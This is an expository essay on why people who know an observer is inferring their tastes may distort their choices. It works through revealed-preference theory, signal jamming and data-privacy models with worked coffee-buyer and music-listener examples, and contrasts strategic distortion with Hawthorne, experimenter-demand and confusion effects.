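# Strategic manipulation of revealed-preference data: why people who know they are being modelled may distort their behaviour

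## What choices are supposed to reveal

Strategic manipulation of revealed-preference data occurs when people choose differently because they know an observer is inferring their tastes from their choices, and they care what the observer will do next. For example, a listener on a streaming service skips a sea shanty she likes. She enjoys one now and then, but she has learned that if she plays it to the end, the next hour will be full of them. If the service's software treats skips as a sign of dislike, it will wrongly classify the song as one she dislikes, but she will get the hour of music she wanted. Experimenters have tested whether listeners do this, using a music player built for the purpose.

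The listener is the subject, the person whose choices someone observes. The streaming service is the observer, whoever infers from those choices what the subject wants. An observer can also be an economist, a shop, an employer or a government planner. They all use the same method, which is older than any streaming service.

### Samuelson's idea and the test for consistency

In 1938, as a doctoral student at Harvard, Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could build the theory of consumer demand on choices. The theory of the day explained purchases by utility, a number representing how highly a person ranks a bundle of goods, which nobody could observe. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes Samuelson's aim as deriving the known laws of demand from observable behaviour alone. How far he meant to go is disputed, though the dispute doesn't affect the method. *Not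 a behaviorist* (Moscati, 2019) argues that from about mid-1938 Samuelson already supported a modest form of utility that only ranks bundles, and that the familiar picture of a young man trying to abolish the concept is misleading.

A revealed preference is a preference that an observer attributes to someone because she chose one option when another was available. *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (Border, 2012) reproduces the passage in which Samuelson applies this idea to purchases in two periods. If the goods someone bought in the second period would have cost no more at first-period prices than she actually spent in the first period, she could have bought them then but chose the first batch instead. Samuelson's postulate is that a person who selects batch one over batch two "does not at the same time select two over one". Economists now call this the weak axiom of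 revealed preference.

A shopper can violate the axiom with only two goods and two budgets. Suppose the shopper has $10 to spend each week. In the first week an apple costs $1 and a loaf of bread costs $2, and in the second week the prices swap.

| | Basket A: 2 apples, 4 loaves | Basket B: 4 apples, 2 loaves |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (apple $1, loaf $2) | $10, bought | $8 |
| Week 2 (apple $2, loaf $1) | $8 | $10, bought |

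In the first week she could have bought basket B and had $2 left for more food. She took A, so if more food is always better for her, A must rank strictly above B. In the second week the same reasoning puts B strictly above A. No ranking can do both. (In each week she bought more of whichever good was dearer, which is why the behaviour looks odd even before any arithmetic.)

Now suppose she had bought 4 apples and 3 loaves in the first week, and 3 apples and 4 loaves in the second. Each basket cost $10 in the week she bought it and $11 in the other week. She could not afford either basket when she chose the other, so her choices are consistent. They also reveal little, because the observer cannot tell which basket she likes better.

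Comparing baskets two at a time can miss inconsistencies. In Border's example, someone picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. No two of these choices conflict, but together they form a cycle. Hendrik Houthakker extended Samuelson's axiom to such chains in 1950, and the version now in general use is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define it in terms of the bundle $x^t$ that the subject bought at prices $p^t$. This bundle is revealed preferred to any bundle that would have cost no more at those prices, and strictly revealed preferred to any that would have cost less. The data satisfy GARP if they contain no chain in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

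Anyone who buys the best bundle she can afford, by some fixed ranking in which more is better, will satisfy GARP. Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse in 1967. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains it, that is, when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing function gives every bundle the subject bought at least as high a value as anything else she could have afforded at the time. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.) Both conditions are in turn equivalent to the existence of a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ for each purchase such that

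$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t\cdot(x^s - x^t)\quad\text{for every pair of purchases } s \text{ and } t.$$

Here $u^t$ is the utility of the bundle bought at time $t$, $\lambda^t$ is what an extra dollar was worth to the subject at that time, and the last term is how much more bundle $s$ would have cost than bundle $t$ at the prices of time $t$.

The shopper in the table fails the test. Basket B was $2 cheaper than A in the first week, so the inequality requires $u^B \le u^A - 2\lambda^1$. The second week requires $u^A \le u^B - 2\lambda^2$. Adding the two gives $0 \le -2(\lambda^1+\lambda^2)$, which is impossible when both lambdas are positive. For the shopper with the other pair of baskets, the basket she didn't buy cost $1 more each week, so setting both utilities to 0 and both lambdas to 1 satisfies the inequalities. Afriat's construction turns those numbers into a utility function,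 which for $a$ apples and $b$ loaves is the smaller of $a+2b-10$ and $2a+b-10$. By that measure, nothing else she could have bought in either week was better than what she chose.

Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without a condition such as "more is better", every data set passes, because a person who is indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything. The other requirements, continuity and concavity, add no further restriction. Krishnamurthy (2025) notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that no finite set of purchases can expose a failure of either. Krishnamurthy also stresses that the utility function is never unique. Any rescaling that keeps the order fits equally well, so the observer ends up with a set of candidates.

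Border quotes the economist Hal Varian's account of the aims of applied work on demand, which are to check whether a consumer's behaviour is consistent, recover the preferences behind it, and forecast what the consumer will do at untried prices. Forecasting is what makes money for a shop or a streaming service, and it is also where a wrong inference does harm. Afriat's theorem offers limited protection, because it guarantees only that *some* utility function fits a set of consistent choices, and a subject who steadily imitates a person with different tastes will also pass the consistency test.

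### Choosing as if nobody were watching

Inferring a person's own tastes from a consistent record of choices requires assuming that the choices depend on the options, and not on who is watching or how they will use what they see. The theorem does not supply this assumption.

This assumption was safe in the setting where the theory developed. Shoppers in 1938 had little reason to worry that a seller would estimate their utility functions. Laffont (2018), in *Revelation of Preferences*, attributes the revealing to "competitive rational consumers". A competitive consumer is too small a part of the market for her purchases to move the price. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, likewise limits the history of consumer choice theory to prices that the buyer takes as given, and lists strategic choice among the later adaptations of the core framework.

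When a purchase can change the next price, or skipping a song can change what plays next, the subject is choosing two things at once, one now and one later, and the observer records only the first. Such gaps in the record can undermine revealed-preference tests. As Heufer and van Bruggen (2016) recount in *Afriat in the Lab*, Varian showed in 1988 that if the observer knows every price but cannot see how much the subject buys of just one good, GARP rules out nothing, because some quantities of the hidden good will always make the whole record consistent. Heufer and van Bruggen then prove that GARP can again rule out some behaviour if the prices of the unobserved goods, and spending on them, stay the same from one choice to the next. They argue that this normally holds in a laboratory, because outside conditions do not change during a session.

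This does not hold for the listener, because her choice from the recorded menu also affects the next hour of music, which is not on that menu. The parallel with Varian's theorem is loose, since future playlists have no unit price, but the problem is similar because the hidden part of the bundle changes with the visible part.

The problem can also be understood in terms of beliefs, because choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believed. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's later choices badly. The relevant beliefs include those about the observer. With the same tastes, the listener skips a song if she thinks the skip will steer the playlist and listens if she thinks it won't. An observer who doesn't know what she believes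 can therefore misread her tastes, even though she, unlike Sam, is not mistaken.

Some economists and philosophers would deny that anything has failed. On the behaviourist reading of the theory, which Beck describes and rejects, a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices. The skip is then part of the pattern and cannot misrepresent an underlying taste, but the options need to be described in more detail. Beck discusses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which a woman drinks coffee one day and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her choices look inconsistent until the description includes the meeting. Similarly, on this reading, the listener turned down a shanty followed by an hour of shanties, rather than a shanty alone.

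This redescription is formally sound, but it helps the service very little. The service cannot specify the finer options until it knows what she expects it to do with her choice, and the record doesn't include that expectation. The coarse record also can't support a forecast for a setting where the consequences are different, such as a friend's party where somebody else controls the music. At most, the redescription weakens the assumption by allowing the choice to depend on the observer, provided that the observer knows how it does.

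Research that teaches computers to infer preferences has mostly kept the strong form. *Learning from Stochastically Revealed Preference* (Birge, Li and Sun, 2022) studies a learner that sees what many customers buy and tries to estimate how their tastes are distributed. Each customer buys whatever gives the most total utility within a budget. Tastes may differ between customers, and in one variant a small fraction of them may be corrupted in any way. But the model assumes that customers choose the same way whether or not anyone is learning from their purchases. Birge and colleagues cite Dong and colleagues (2018) on agents who deliberately hide their true actions.

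Military engineers have had more reason to drop the assumption. In a monograph, Krishnamurthy applies Afriat's theorem to radars that adapt their signals to a target. A drone varies its movements, records how the radar responds, and tests whether the responses are consistent with maximizing some utility function. Krishnamurthy then considers how to design a radar that hides its utility function from this analysis, or how a smart sensor can "act dumb".

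### When the subject takes the observer into account

A subject who thinks about the observer is playing a game in the economists' sense, since what is best for either of them depends on what the other does. In game theory, the subject's *type* is the private fact about them that the observer wants to learn. It may be a taste, a valuation or an ability, such as the most a shopper would pay for a winter coat or how many boxes a warehouse worker could pack in an hour if she tried.

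The *naive choice* is what the subject would choose if the choice had no effect on any later inference. The listener's naive choice is to let the shanty play. A *strategic distortion* is a departure from the naive choice made to change what the observer infers. Her skip is a strategic distortion, but it would not have been one if she had skipped because her phone rang, even if the software's inference was badly wrong as a result.

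The risk an inference poses to a subject depends on what the observer is free to do with it. *Commitment* is the observer's ability to bind itself in advance to how it will use what it learns. A shop has commitment if it has signed a contract to charge returning customers last year's price. If it has only promised to do so, and would earn more by breaking the promise, it lacks commitment, and a sensible customer will act as though the promise may be broken.

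A procedure is *incentive compatible* if subjects do best by answering truthfully or choosing naively. Laboratory tests of GARP aim for this by asking the subject to choose from each of many budgets, then paying out on one of them, drawn at random. If she weighs outcomes by their probabilities, as expected-utility theory assumes, and her early choices do not affect later budgets, her best plan is to choose her favourite bundle from each budget as though it were the only one. Heufer and van Bruggen explain that most conclusions from such data depend on subjects treating each budget separately, and they cite generally reassuring evidence from Hey and Lee (2005) that subjects do.

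In an *equilibrium* of such a game, each side does as well as it can given the other's behaviour, and the observer draws correct inferences from each choice, given which types make it. The equilibrium is *separating* if different types behave differently and so reveal themselves, and *pooling* if they behave alike and reveal nothing. Suppose a shop will raise next month's price for anyone who pays full price today. If keen shoppers wait for the sale along with the lukewarm ones, the types pool and the shop cannot tell them apart. If the keen ones are too impatient to wait, they buy today and the types separate.

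Distorted choices can distinguish people whose naive choices would look the same. Two listeners might both like a shanty that a music service plays, though one wants a whole evening of shanties and the other wants only one. If both choose naively, both let it play, and the service cannot distinguish them. If the second listener skips it to avoid being played more, their choices differ. A service that treats the skip as dislike is still wrong about her opinion of the song, but one that accounts for why people like her skip can infer that she wants only one shanty, which her naive choice would not have revealed.

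## When distortion pays, and in which direction

To distort a choice, a subject has to give something up. The listener who skips a shanty loses three minutes of a song she likes. She has a reason to accept a loss like this only if four things are true:

1. She believes that an observer will infer something from her choice.
2. The inference will change something she cares about.
3. She would be better off if the observer inferred something other than the truth.
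4. Changing the choice costs her less than she gains from the changed inference.

A subject who does what is best for her will distort her choices if all four conditions hold, and will choose naively if any of them fails.

Whether people distort their behaviour depends on how they believe their data is used, even if they are wrong. A supermarket customer who has never wondered what her loyalty card is for buys what she likes, whatever the supermarket does with the record. A man who wrongly thinks that his insurer sees his grocery receipts may not buy the doughnuts he wants.

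In a one-off encounter, what the other party infers about a person has no consequences for her. A driver who pays cash for lunch at a roadside café she will never visit again has no reason to care what the café concludes about her taste in soup. But an encounter is one-off only if nobody else sees the record of it. In *Information Revelation and Privacy Protection*, Argenziano and Bonatti (2020) model a consumer who buys from one firm and then from another. She makes her first purchase naively unless the second firm can see it, in which case she generally has a reason to distort it, even though she will never deal with the first firm again.

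People have no reason to mislead an observer who shares their interests. A patient's answers at an eye test matter a lot, but lying about which lens makes the letters sharper would only get her the wrong glasses. People can still gain from distortion, though, when the observer uses what it learns to help. If a restaurant gives its best tables to the people who love the food most, each customer would like to seem a little keener than she is.

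People would lose too much by altering some choices. Someone with diabetes can't cut her insulin to persuade a pharmacy that she barely wants it. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a Duke University lecture on what company managers tell investors, similarly describes truthful disclosure as equivalent to an infinite cost of lying.

### How much to distort

Consider a woman who would buy 10 ounces of coffee beans a week if nobody kept count. Call this amount $t$, her type, and call the amount she actually buys $x$. Buying more or less than she wants costs her $(x-t)^2/2$ dollars' worth of enjoyment. The shop takes her purchases at face value and will use its estimate of her appetite to set her future prices, so that each ounce in the estimate will cost her $b$ dollars. Her total cost is

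$$\frac{(x-t)^2}{2} + b\,x.$$

Buying slightly more changes the first term at the rate $x-t$ and the second at the rate $b$. The total is lowest where these rates sum to zero, at $x = t - b$. If $b$ is 2, she buys 8 ounces, losing 2 dollars' worth of enjoyment and paying 16 dollars later, for a total of 18. If she bought the full 10 ounces, she would lose no enjoyment but pay 20 dollars later.

She gains even from a tiny distortion. If she buys a tenth of an ounce less than she wants, she loses half a cent of enjoyment and saves 20 cents. In general, a cut of $d$ ounces loses her $d^2/2$ and saves her $bd$, so halving the cut halves the saving but reduces the loss to a quarter. The loss is second order and the saving is first order, because she barely notices a small change from her ideal amount, whereas the shop's estimate changes in proportion to the cut. However small her stake $b$ is,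 some cut is therefore worth making. Argenziano and Bonatti use the same reasoning to show that naive behaviour cannot be an equilibrium in their model when the second firm's offer gets better or worse for her as its estimate rises. This remains true if deviating is more costly. If each deviation lost her $c$ times as much, she would still cut her purchase, but by $b/c$ ounces instead of $b$.

The argument depends on her being able to adjust by any amount. Suppose the shop sells beans only in sealed 10-ounce bags, and reads a purchase as an appetite of 10 and no purchase as an appetite of zero. She can then look less keen only by going without coffee, and she would lose 50 dollars' worth of enjoyment to save 20 dollars. So she buys the bag, which is also her naive choice. She would go without only if her stake rose above 5 dollars an ounce, and she would then go straight from no distortion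 to the largest possible.

Her neighbours may behave differently. If they choose naively, those who want more than 5 ounces buy a bag rather than nothing. With a stake of 2 dollars an ounce, only those who want more than 7 ounces buy one, so only those who want between 5 and 7 change their choice, and they go without. When people can adjust freely, everybody distorts a little, but when the choice is all-or-nothing, only people who were close to indifferent do.

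### When the observer corrects for it

A shop that understands its customer will add the missing 2 ounces back to its estimate. This need not end the distortion, even though she can no longer fool the shop. The table shows her costs in dollars, first when the shop takes her purchase at face value and then when it adds 2 ounces.

| Ounces bought | Lost enjoyment | Later payment, face value | Total, face value | Later payment, 2 added | Total, 2 added |
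|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 18 | 18.50 | 22 | 22.50 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| 7 | 4.50 | 14 | 18.50 | 18 | 22.50 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 16 | 24 |

The correction raises every total by $4, so 8 ounces is still her best choice. The shop now estimates her appetite correctly, at 10 ounces, so she has gained nothing by drinking less. But if she went back to buying 10, the shop would estimate her appetite at 12 ounces and she would pay $24.

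Economists call this signal jamming, meaning distortion that persists even though the observer expects it and corrects for it. The customer ends up $2 worse off than if she had bought naively and the shop had believed her. That arrangement would not last, because if the shop believed her, she could save $2 by cutting back to 8 ounces. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The shop could weaken her incentive to distort by making its estimate depend less on her purchases, but she would have to trust it to keep to that rule once it had her data.

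The idea goes back to a model of careers that the economist Bengt Holmström circulated as a working paper in 1982 and published in 1999, according to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*. In *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999), a manager's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and employers see only the output. Because employers compete for managers, they pay each one in advance what they expect that manager to produce. A manager who works harder this year produces more, and employers might attribute this to talent and pay more next year. But employers can work out how hard a manager in this position will work, and they subtract that effort before judging talent. In Holmstrom's words, the manager "cannot fool the market". Holmstrom likens the result to a rat race, in which managers work hard anyway because employers would subtract the expected effort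 from an idle manager's output too, and conclude that the manager had little talent.

The incentive lasts only while employers are still learning about a manager's talent. If talent is fixed, a long record reveals it almost completely, so another year's output hardly changes anyone's opinion and effort falls towards zero. If talent drifts over time, employers keep learning, so managers keep making some effort to impress them. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected mathematical errors in this part of the paper and found that its results remain qualitatively the same.

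Unlike the coffee buyer, Holmstrom's managers don't know their own type, since they know no more about their talent than employers do. They can still distort the signal, because signal jamming requires only an action the observer cannot see. The distortion can also be useful in Holmstrom's model, because it motivates people to work when their pay does not depend on this year's results, whereas the coffee buyer's missing 2 ounces benefit nobody.

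The name comes from work on a different problem, Fudenberg and Tirole's (1986) *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*. In it, a new firm looks at its profits to decide whether to stay in a market, and an established rival preys on it to interfere with that inference. Stein credits this paper and Holmström's for the method, and applies it to companies whose managers care about today's share price. Those managers give up good investments to raise current earnings. Investors expect this and discount the earnings by the right amount, but they would also discount the earnings of a manager who stopped.

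In Stein's model, managers distort only if they care about the current share price, and they distort more when investors rely more on current earnings to predict future ones. Stein suggests that young technology companies may therefore face less pressure than mature ones, because investors can learn little from current earnings about a product the companies have yet to develop.

### When the observer doesn't know the stake

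The shop in the example could recover the woman's appetite exactly, because it knew $b$ and could compute $t = x + b$. Jiang solves the same model with the sign reversed. Managers inflate their reports, investors subtract the inflation, and the only result is waste. But Jiang says this does not seem consistent with empirical findings, and then considers a version where investors don't know how much each manager cares about the share price.

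The coffee shop would have the same difficulty if its customers' stakes differed. A purchase of 8 ounces could come from someone who wants 10 and has a stake of 2 dollars an ounce, from someone who wants 13 and has a stake of 5, or from someone who wants 8 and doesn't care what the shop thinks. No single correction would be right for all three. The accounting researchers Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia worked out the consequences in 2000, and Jiang and Nguyen (2015) go through their model step by step in *Reporting Bias*.

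For the coffee shop, it works as follows. Suppose that appetites and stakes both follow bell curves, with variances $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, and that knowing one tells the shop nothing about the other. The shop raises its estimate by some fraction $\beta$ of an ounce for each extra ounce a customer buys. An extra ounce then costs her $\beta b$ dollars later instead of $b$, so she buys $t - \beta b$. Given that customers behave this way, the fraction that best predicts their appetites is

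$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \beta^2\sigma_b^2}.$$

$\beta$ appears on both sides because the shop's reliance on the data affects how much customers distort, and their distortion affects how far the shop should rely on the data. If all customers have the same stake, $\sigma_b^2$ is zero, $\beta$ is 1 and the shop learns each customer's appetite exactly. If stakes vary as much as appetites, $\beta$ is about 0.68. If the standard deviation of stakes is twice that of appetites, $\beta$ is one half. Purchases leave a share $1-\beta$ of the variance in appetites unexplained, which is about a third in the second case and half in the third.

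The shop still estimates customers' appetites correctly on average, but it overestimates those of customers with low stakes and underestimates those of customers with high stakes. A calculation in Nguyen's slides, applied to the shop, implies that customers gain from being able to distort if their stake is more than twice the average, or if they want to look keen when most people want to look indifferent. Customers with an ordinary stake lose, because the shop's correction cancels what they gain and they still drink less coffee than they want.

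An observer's correction also hurts anyone who doesn't know about it. If a shop adds 2 ounces to every customer's purchases in its estimates, a customer who is unaware of this and buys the 10 ounces she wants is charged as a 12-ounce customer.

Some evidence supports the central prediction that observers respond less to a report when they are less sure of the reporter's motives. Jiang cites a 2018 study by Ferri and colleagues that confirmed it using the 2006 executive pay disclosures, from which investors learned more about what managers stood to gain. Hidden differences in gaming ability, meaning how easily a subject can shift a measured action, cause a similar loss of information.

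### Understating and overstating

The coffee buyer understates her appetite because a higher estimate costs her money. If a higher estimate instead brought her benefits worth $2 an ounce, such as fresher beans, she would buy 12 ounces by the same arithmetic. Argenziano and Bonatti derive the direction of distortion from how a firm uses the data.

In their model, a consumer's type $t$ is her basic willingness to pay. The second firm sees what she bought from the first, forms an estimate $m$ of her type, and chooses both a price and a quality level for her. A firm that thinks she is keen will charge her more, but it may also find it worthwhile to offer her something better. Argenziano and Bonatti summarise the balance in a number, $\lambda$, which measures how much the overall offer improves for her when the firm's estimate rises by one unit. For a firm that can change only its price, $\lambda$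 is $-\tfrac12$. It is positive for a firm whose customers care enough about quality. In equilibrium, her benefit from dealing with the second firm is

$$\frac{(t+\lambda m)^2}{2},$$

so she wants the firm to underestimate her if $\lambda$ is negative and to overestimate her if it is positive.

When she knows $\lambda$, she buys from the first firm as though her type were $(1+\lambda)t$. If her type is 10 and the second firm can change only its price, she behaves like a naive customer of type 5. If $\lambda$ is $+\tfrac12$, she behaves like one of type 15. Keener customers distort more, because they buy more units and so gain more from a better offer on each. The second firm allows for all this and learns her type exactly. (Argenziano and Bonatti consider only equilibria in which behaviour changes in a straight line with type. Such equilibria are always separating, so their model leaves out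 the possibility that customers pool.)

They connect the downward distortion with the ratchet effect, in which people hold back for fear of harsher terms later. They borrow the phrase "niche envy" for the upward distortion from a 2008 book by Joseph Turow about marketing. A consumer with niche envy buys more than she wants so that a firm will treat her as a valuable customer. She does this even though, in their model, consumers gain on average when such a firm knows their true types. As with the restaurant's best tables, a use of data can benefit her without giving her a reason to be truthful.

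Often she won't know how anyone will use her data. In a later paper, Argenziano and Bonatti, in *Data Markets with Privacy-Conscious Consumers*, distinguish "collaborative" uses of data from "adverse" ones and make the consumer uncertain which to expect. The direction of her distortion then depends on the sign of

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}[\lambda(1+\lambda)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the firms she might meet. One might guess that equal chances of $\lambda = -\tfrac12$ and $\lambda = +\tfrac12$ would cancel out. They don't, because the two values contribute $-\tfrac14$ and $+\tfrac34$, which makes $\kappa$ equal to $+\tfrac14$. By their formula, she buys as though her type were about 21 per cent higher than it is. She will buy a lot if the offer turns out well, so improving a good offer helps her on many units, whereas making a bad offer slightly worse hurts her on only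 a few. For the same reason, greater uncertainty about how firms will use the data pushes her towards overstating.

For this prediction to hold, consumers must have a fair idea of which firms will see their data and what those firms will do with it, which is a lot to expect. They need to know much less for the simpler part of the result, that people understate a preference when a higher estimate would hurt them and overstate it when a higher estimate would help. But even then, the direction of the distortion depends on what the observer does, whatever its intentions. The streaming service is trying to please the listener, but she still understates her liking for shanties because it responds to one shanty by playing an hour of them.

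### Whether anything is distorted at all

A behaviourist can object that the coffee buyer's purchase, like the listener's skip, distorted nothing. When the shop took purchases at face value, the buyer truthfully chose 8 ounces with a later payment of $16 over 10 ounces with a later payment of $20.

Amartya Sen (1993) gives the objection some support in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, where he argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest declines the last apple in a fruit basket out of politeness, but would take the same apple if the basket held two. If the choices are described only in terms of apples, the guest violates the weak axiom. The woman would look inconsistent in the same way if she bought 8 ounces of coffee from the shop and 10 at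 the same price from a market stall that keeps no records.

Deciding which details belong in the description is harder. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists have to know something about the chooser's mind to do this. According to Beck, Thoma requires the options to match the chooser's beliefs about what her actions will lead to, and to include any feature whose presence or absence would change her choice. By this rule, the later payment belongs in the description. Beck objects that the observer can't find out which features would change her choice without learning what motivates her, which Thoma's rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

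Beliefs also come in degrees. The philosopher Schwarz points out that if you suspect an apple is made of wax, whether you take it depends on how strong the suspicion is. If the coffee buyer thinks there is an even chance that the shop will ignore its records, and she weighs outcomes by their probabilities, she will act as though her stake were $1 an ounce and buy 9 ounces. So will someone who is certain that the shop will use its records but stands to lose half as much.

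As with the listener, the objection defends the theory but not the inference. The shop inferred her appetite for coffee from the ounces she bought, and got it wrong because it had misdescribed what she was choosing between. Even with the right description, it could conclude from a purchase of 8 ounces only that $t - b = 8$, which is one equation with two unknowns. To separate her taste from her stake, the shop would need to know how much she buys when she thinks nobody is keeping count. If it learned that she buys 10 ounces at the market stall, it could conclude that her stake is 2 dollars an ounce, provided that nothing else about the stall makes her want more coffee.

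## Telling strategic distortion from other causes of misleading data

Suppose the coffee buyer does buy 10 ounces at the market stall and 8 at the shop. She may be holding back at the shop to keep her prices down, but other causes could produce the same 2-ounce gap. She may feel self-conscious in front of the shop assistant, think the assistant disapproves of large orders, or have misread the shop's scales. The smell of roasting at the stall may also weaken her resolve to drink less. If she learned for certain that the shop would never act on its records, a strategic distortion would disappear, but the effects of these other causes would remain.

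### Being watched

People sometimes behave differently just because someone is studying them. Social scientists call this the Hawthorne effect, after Western Electric's Hawthorne factory near Chicago, where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927 to see whether better light made people work faster. In the textbook version, output rose with every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the workers were responding to the attention.

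For decades nobody properly analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and most scholars thought they were lost. Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, tracked them down and found the textbook pattern to be "entirely fictional". The engineers had made every lighting change on a Monday, but output jumped just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because Saturday's output was always very low. When the engineers carried on experimenting in only one of the three rooms, output rose substantially in another room too.

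Levitt and List found hints of a subtler Hawthorne effect. Output was 3 to 4 per cent higher during the experiments than before they began, even after they allowed for trends and the amount of light, but this difference disappeared when they added controls for each room in each month. The workers also responded more to lamps, which they knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight. This effect was small: a one-standard-deviation change in the lamps moved output by less than 1 per cent. The lighting experiments are therefore weak evidence for the Hawthorne effect, though it may well exist elsewhere.

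Even a large jump in output would have been hard to interpret, because the engineers varied the lighting but not what the managers would do with the results. Suppose the managers had promised that nobody would use the output figures to set pay or quotas, and the workers had believed them. A woman who worked faster because she enjoyed the attention would have kept up her pace. One who worked faster to impress the managers would have slowed down, and one who had been holding back so that they wouldn't expect more of her would have sped up.

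### Doing what the experimenter seems to want

Subjects may also guess what result a researcher hopes for and act to produce it, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, give the example of a man who would otherwise give a stranger $4 out of $10. In one version of an experiment, he thinks the experimenter wants him to be generous, so he gives $5. In another, he thinks she wants him to be selfish, so he gives nothing. She concludes that the difference between the versions changes giving by $5, when its true effect is zero.

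In their model, a subject weighs what he gets from a choice against his wish to please. Applied to the coffee buyer, whose type is $t$, the model has her choose the amount $x$ that minimizes

$$\frac{(x-t)^2}{2} - \phi h\,x,$$

where $\phi$ is how much she wants to please the observer, and $h$ runs from $-1$ if she is sure the observer wants a small purchase to $+1$ if she is sure it wants a large one. She buys $t + \phi h$. If $\phi$ is 2 and $h$ is $-1$, she buys 8 ounces, just as she did when she was protecting herself from higher prices. The arithmetic is the same, with $\phi h$ in place of $-b$, so the shop cannot tell from her purchases alone whether she is being obliging or looking after herself.

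De Quidt and colleagues created demand effects to find out how large they might be. They ran 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 people online, telling some that they expected participants to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and others that they expected less. If these hints are stronger than any in an ordinary experiment, the undistorted average lies between the two groups' averages. The gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. It was close to zero when people did a dull typing task without performance pay, and reached 0.29 when they decided how much money to return to a stranger who had trusted them with it.

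A blunter message told participants they would "do us a favor" by choosing more, or by choosing less, and widened the average gap to 0.6 standard deviations. When people did a task first without this message and then with it, about 65 per cent changed their choice in the direction requested, 30 per cent didn't change it and 5 per cent changed it in the opposite direction.

The smaller figure is reassuring for most laboratory work, but it depends on the mild hints outweighing whatever subjects pick up for themselves, which nobody can test directly. As a rough check, de Quidt and colleagues looked at five earlier studies of giving that had varied either how anonymous the subjects were or whether a white foreigner was present. Giving fell by about 21 per cent on average in those studies, compared with a difference of 17 per cent between the two mild hints, so in some experiments the mild hints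 may be too weak to outweigh what subjects pick up.

Assuring subjects that their choices cannot affect them later would not remove a wish to please the experimenter, unless they want to please because they expect a reward. Subjects with that motive, which the model allows for, are distorting their choices strategically.

De Quidt and colleagues also compared people who chose for real money with people who chose hypothetically, and the two groups responded to the hints about equally. That comparison varied the stakes of the choice itself but not how much depended on what the observer inferred. Raising the stakes of the choice should reduce strategic distortion, because subjects give up more by distorting, while raising the stakes of the inference should increase it, because they gain more.

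### Misunderstanding the task

Some choices mislead because the chooser has misunderstood the rules. Timothy Cason and Charles Plott showed this in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (2014) by trying to measure a value they already knew. They gave each subject a card that they would buy back for $2, and asked for the lowest price she would accept for it. The subject then uncovered a randomly drawn price. If it was at least as high as hers, she sold the card at that price. Otherwise she got the $2.

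The best answer is $2. If she asks for $3 and the random price is $2.50, she gets $2 when she could have had $2.50. If she asks for $1 and the random price is $1.50, she gets $1.50 when she could have had $2. Only about one subject in six gave the right answer on the first attempt. More did on the second, but most still got it wrong. Many of the errors make sense if the subjects thought they would receive the price they asked for, as in an ordinary sale.

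These subjects had no reason to mislead anyone, because the experimenters had set the card's value themselves. The error rate therefore shows how badly choices can misrepresent a known preference even without a strategic motive. An observer who saw only a high asking price might easily mistake it for shrewd bargaining. Practice could help distinguish confusion from strategy, since people who misunderstand a task should make fewer mistakes with experience, whereas people who distort their choices strategically may get better at it as they learn how the observer reacts.

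### Wanting two things at once

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can misread its users even if it only wants to make them happy. In their example, a party guest eats most of a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

They model a user as two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next post or video whenever the current one appeals to it. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. Let $p$ be the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, and $q$ the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Each item is worth $v$ to the reflective self while its interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and takes up time that would be worth $W$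 elsewhere. The expected number of items viewed, $T$, and the expected net benefit to the reflective self, $S$, are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first part of each formula covers the time when she wants to be on the app, and the second covers the time when she can't bring herself to leave. If $S$ would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table sets $v$ to 2 and $W$ to 1.

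| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 5 items to 8, so the platform can't tell from session length which one has helped her. If it keeps making the content harder to put down, sessions grow to 10 items, and her net benefit is then zero. If they grow any longer, she quits, which the platform won't expect if it took the longer sessions as a sign of growing enjoyment.

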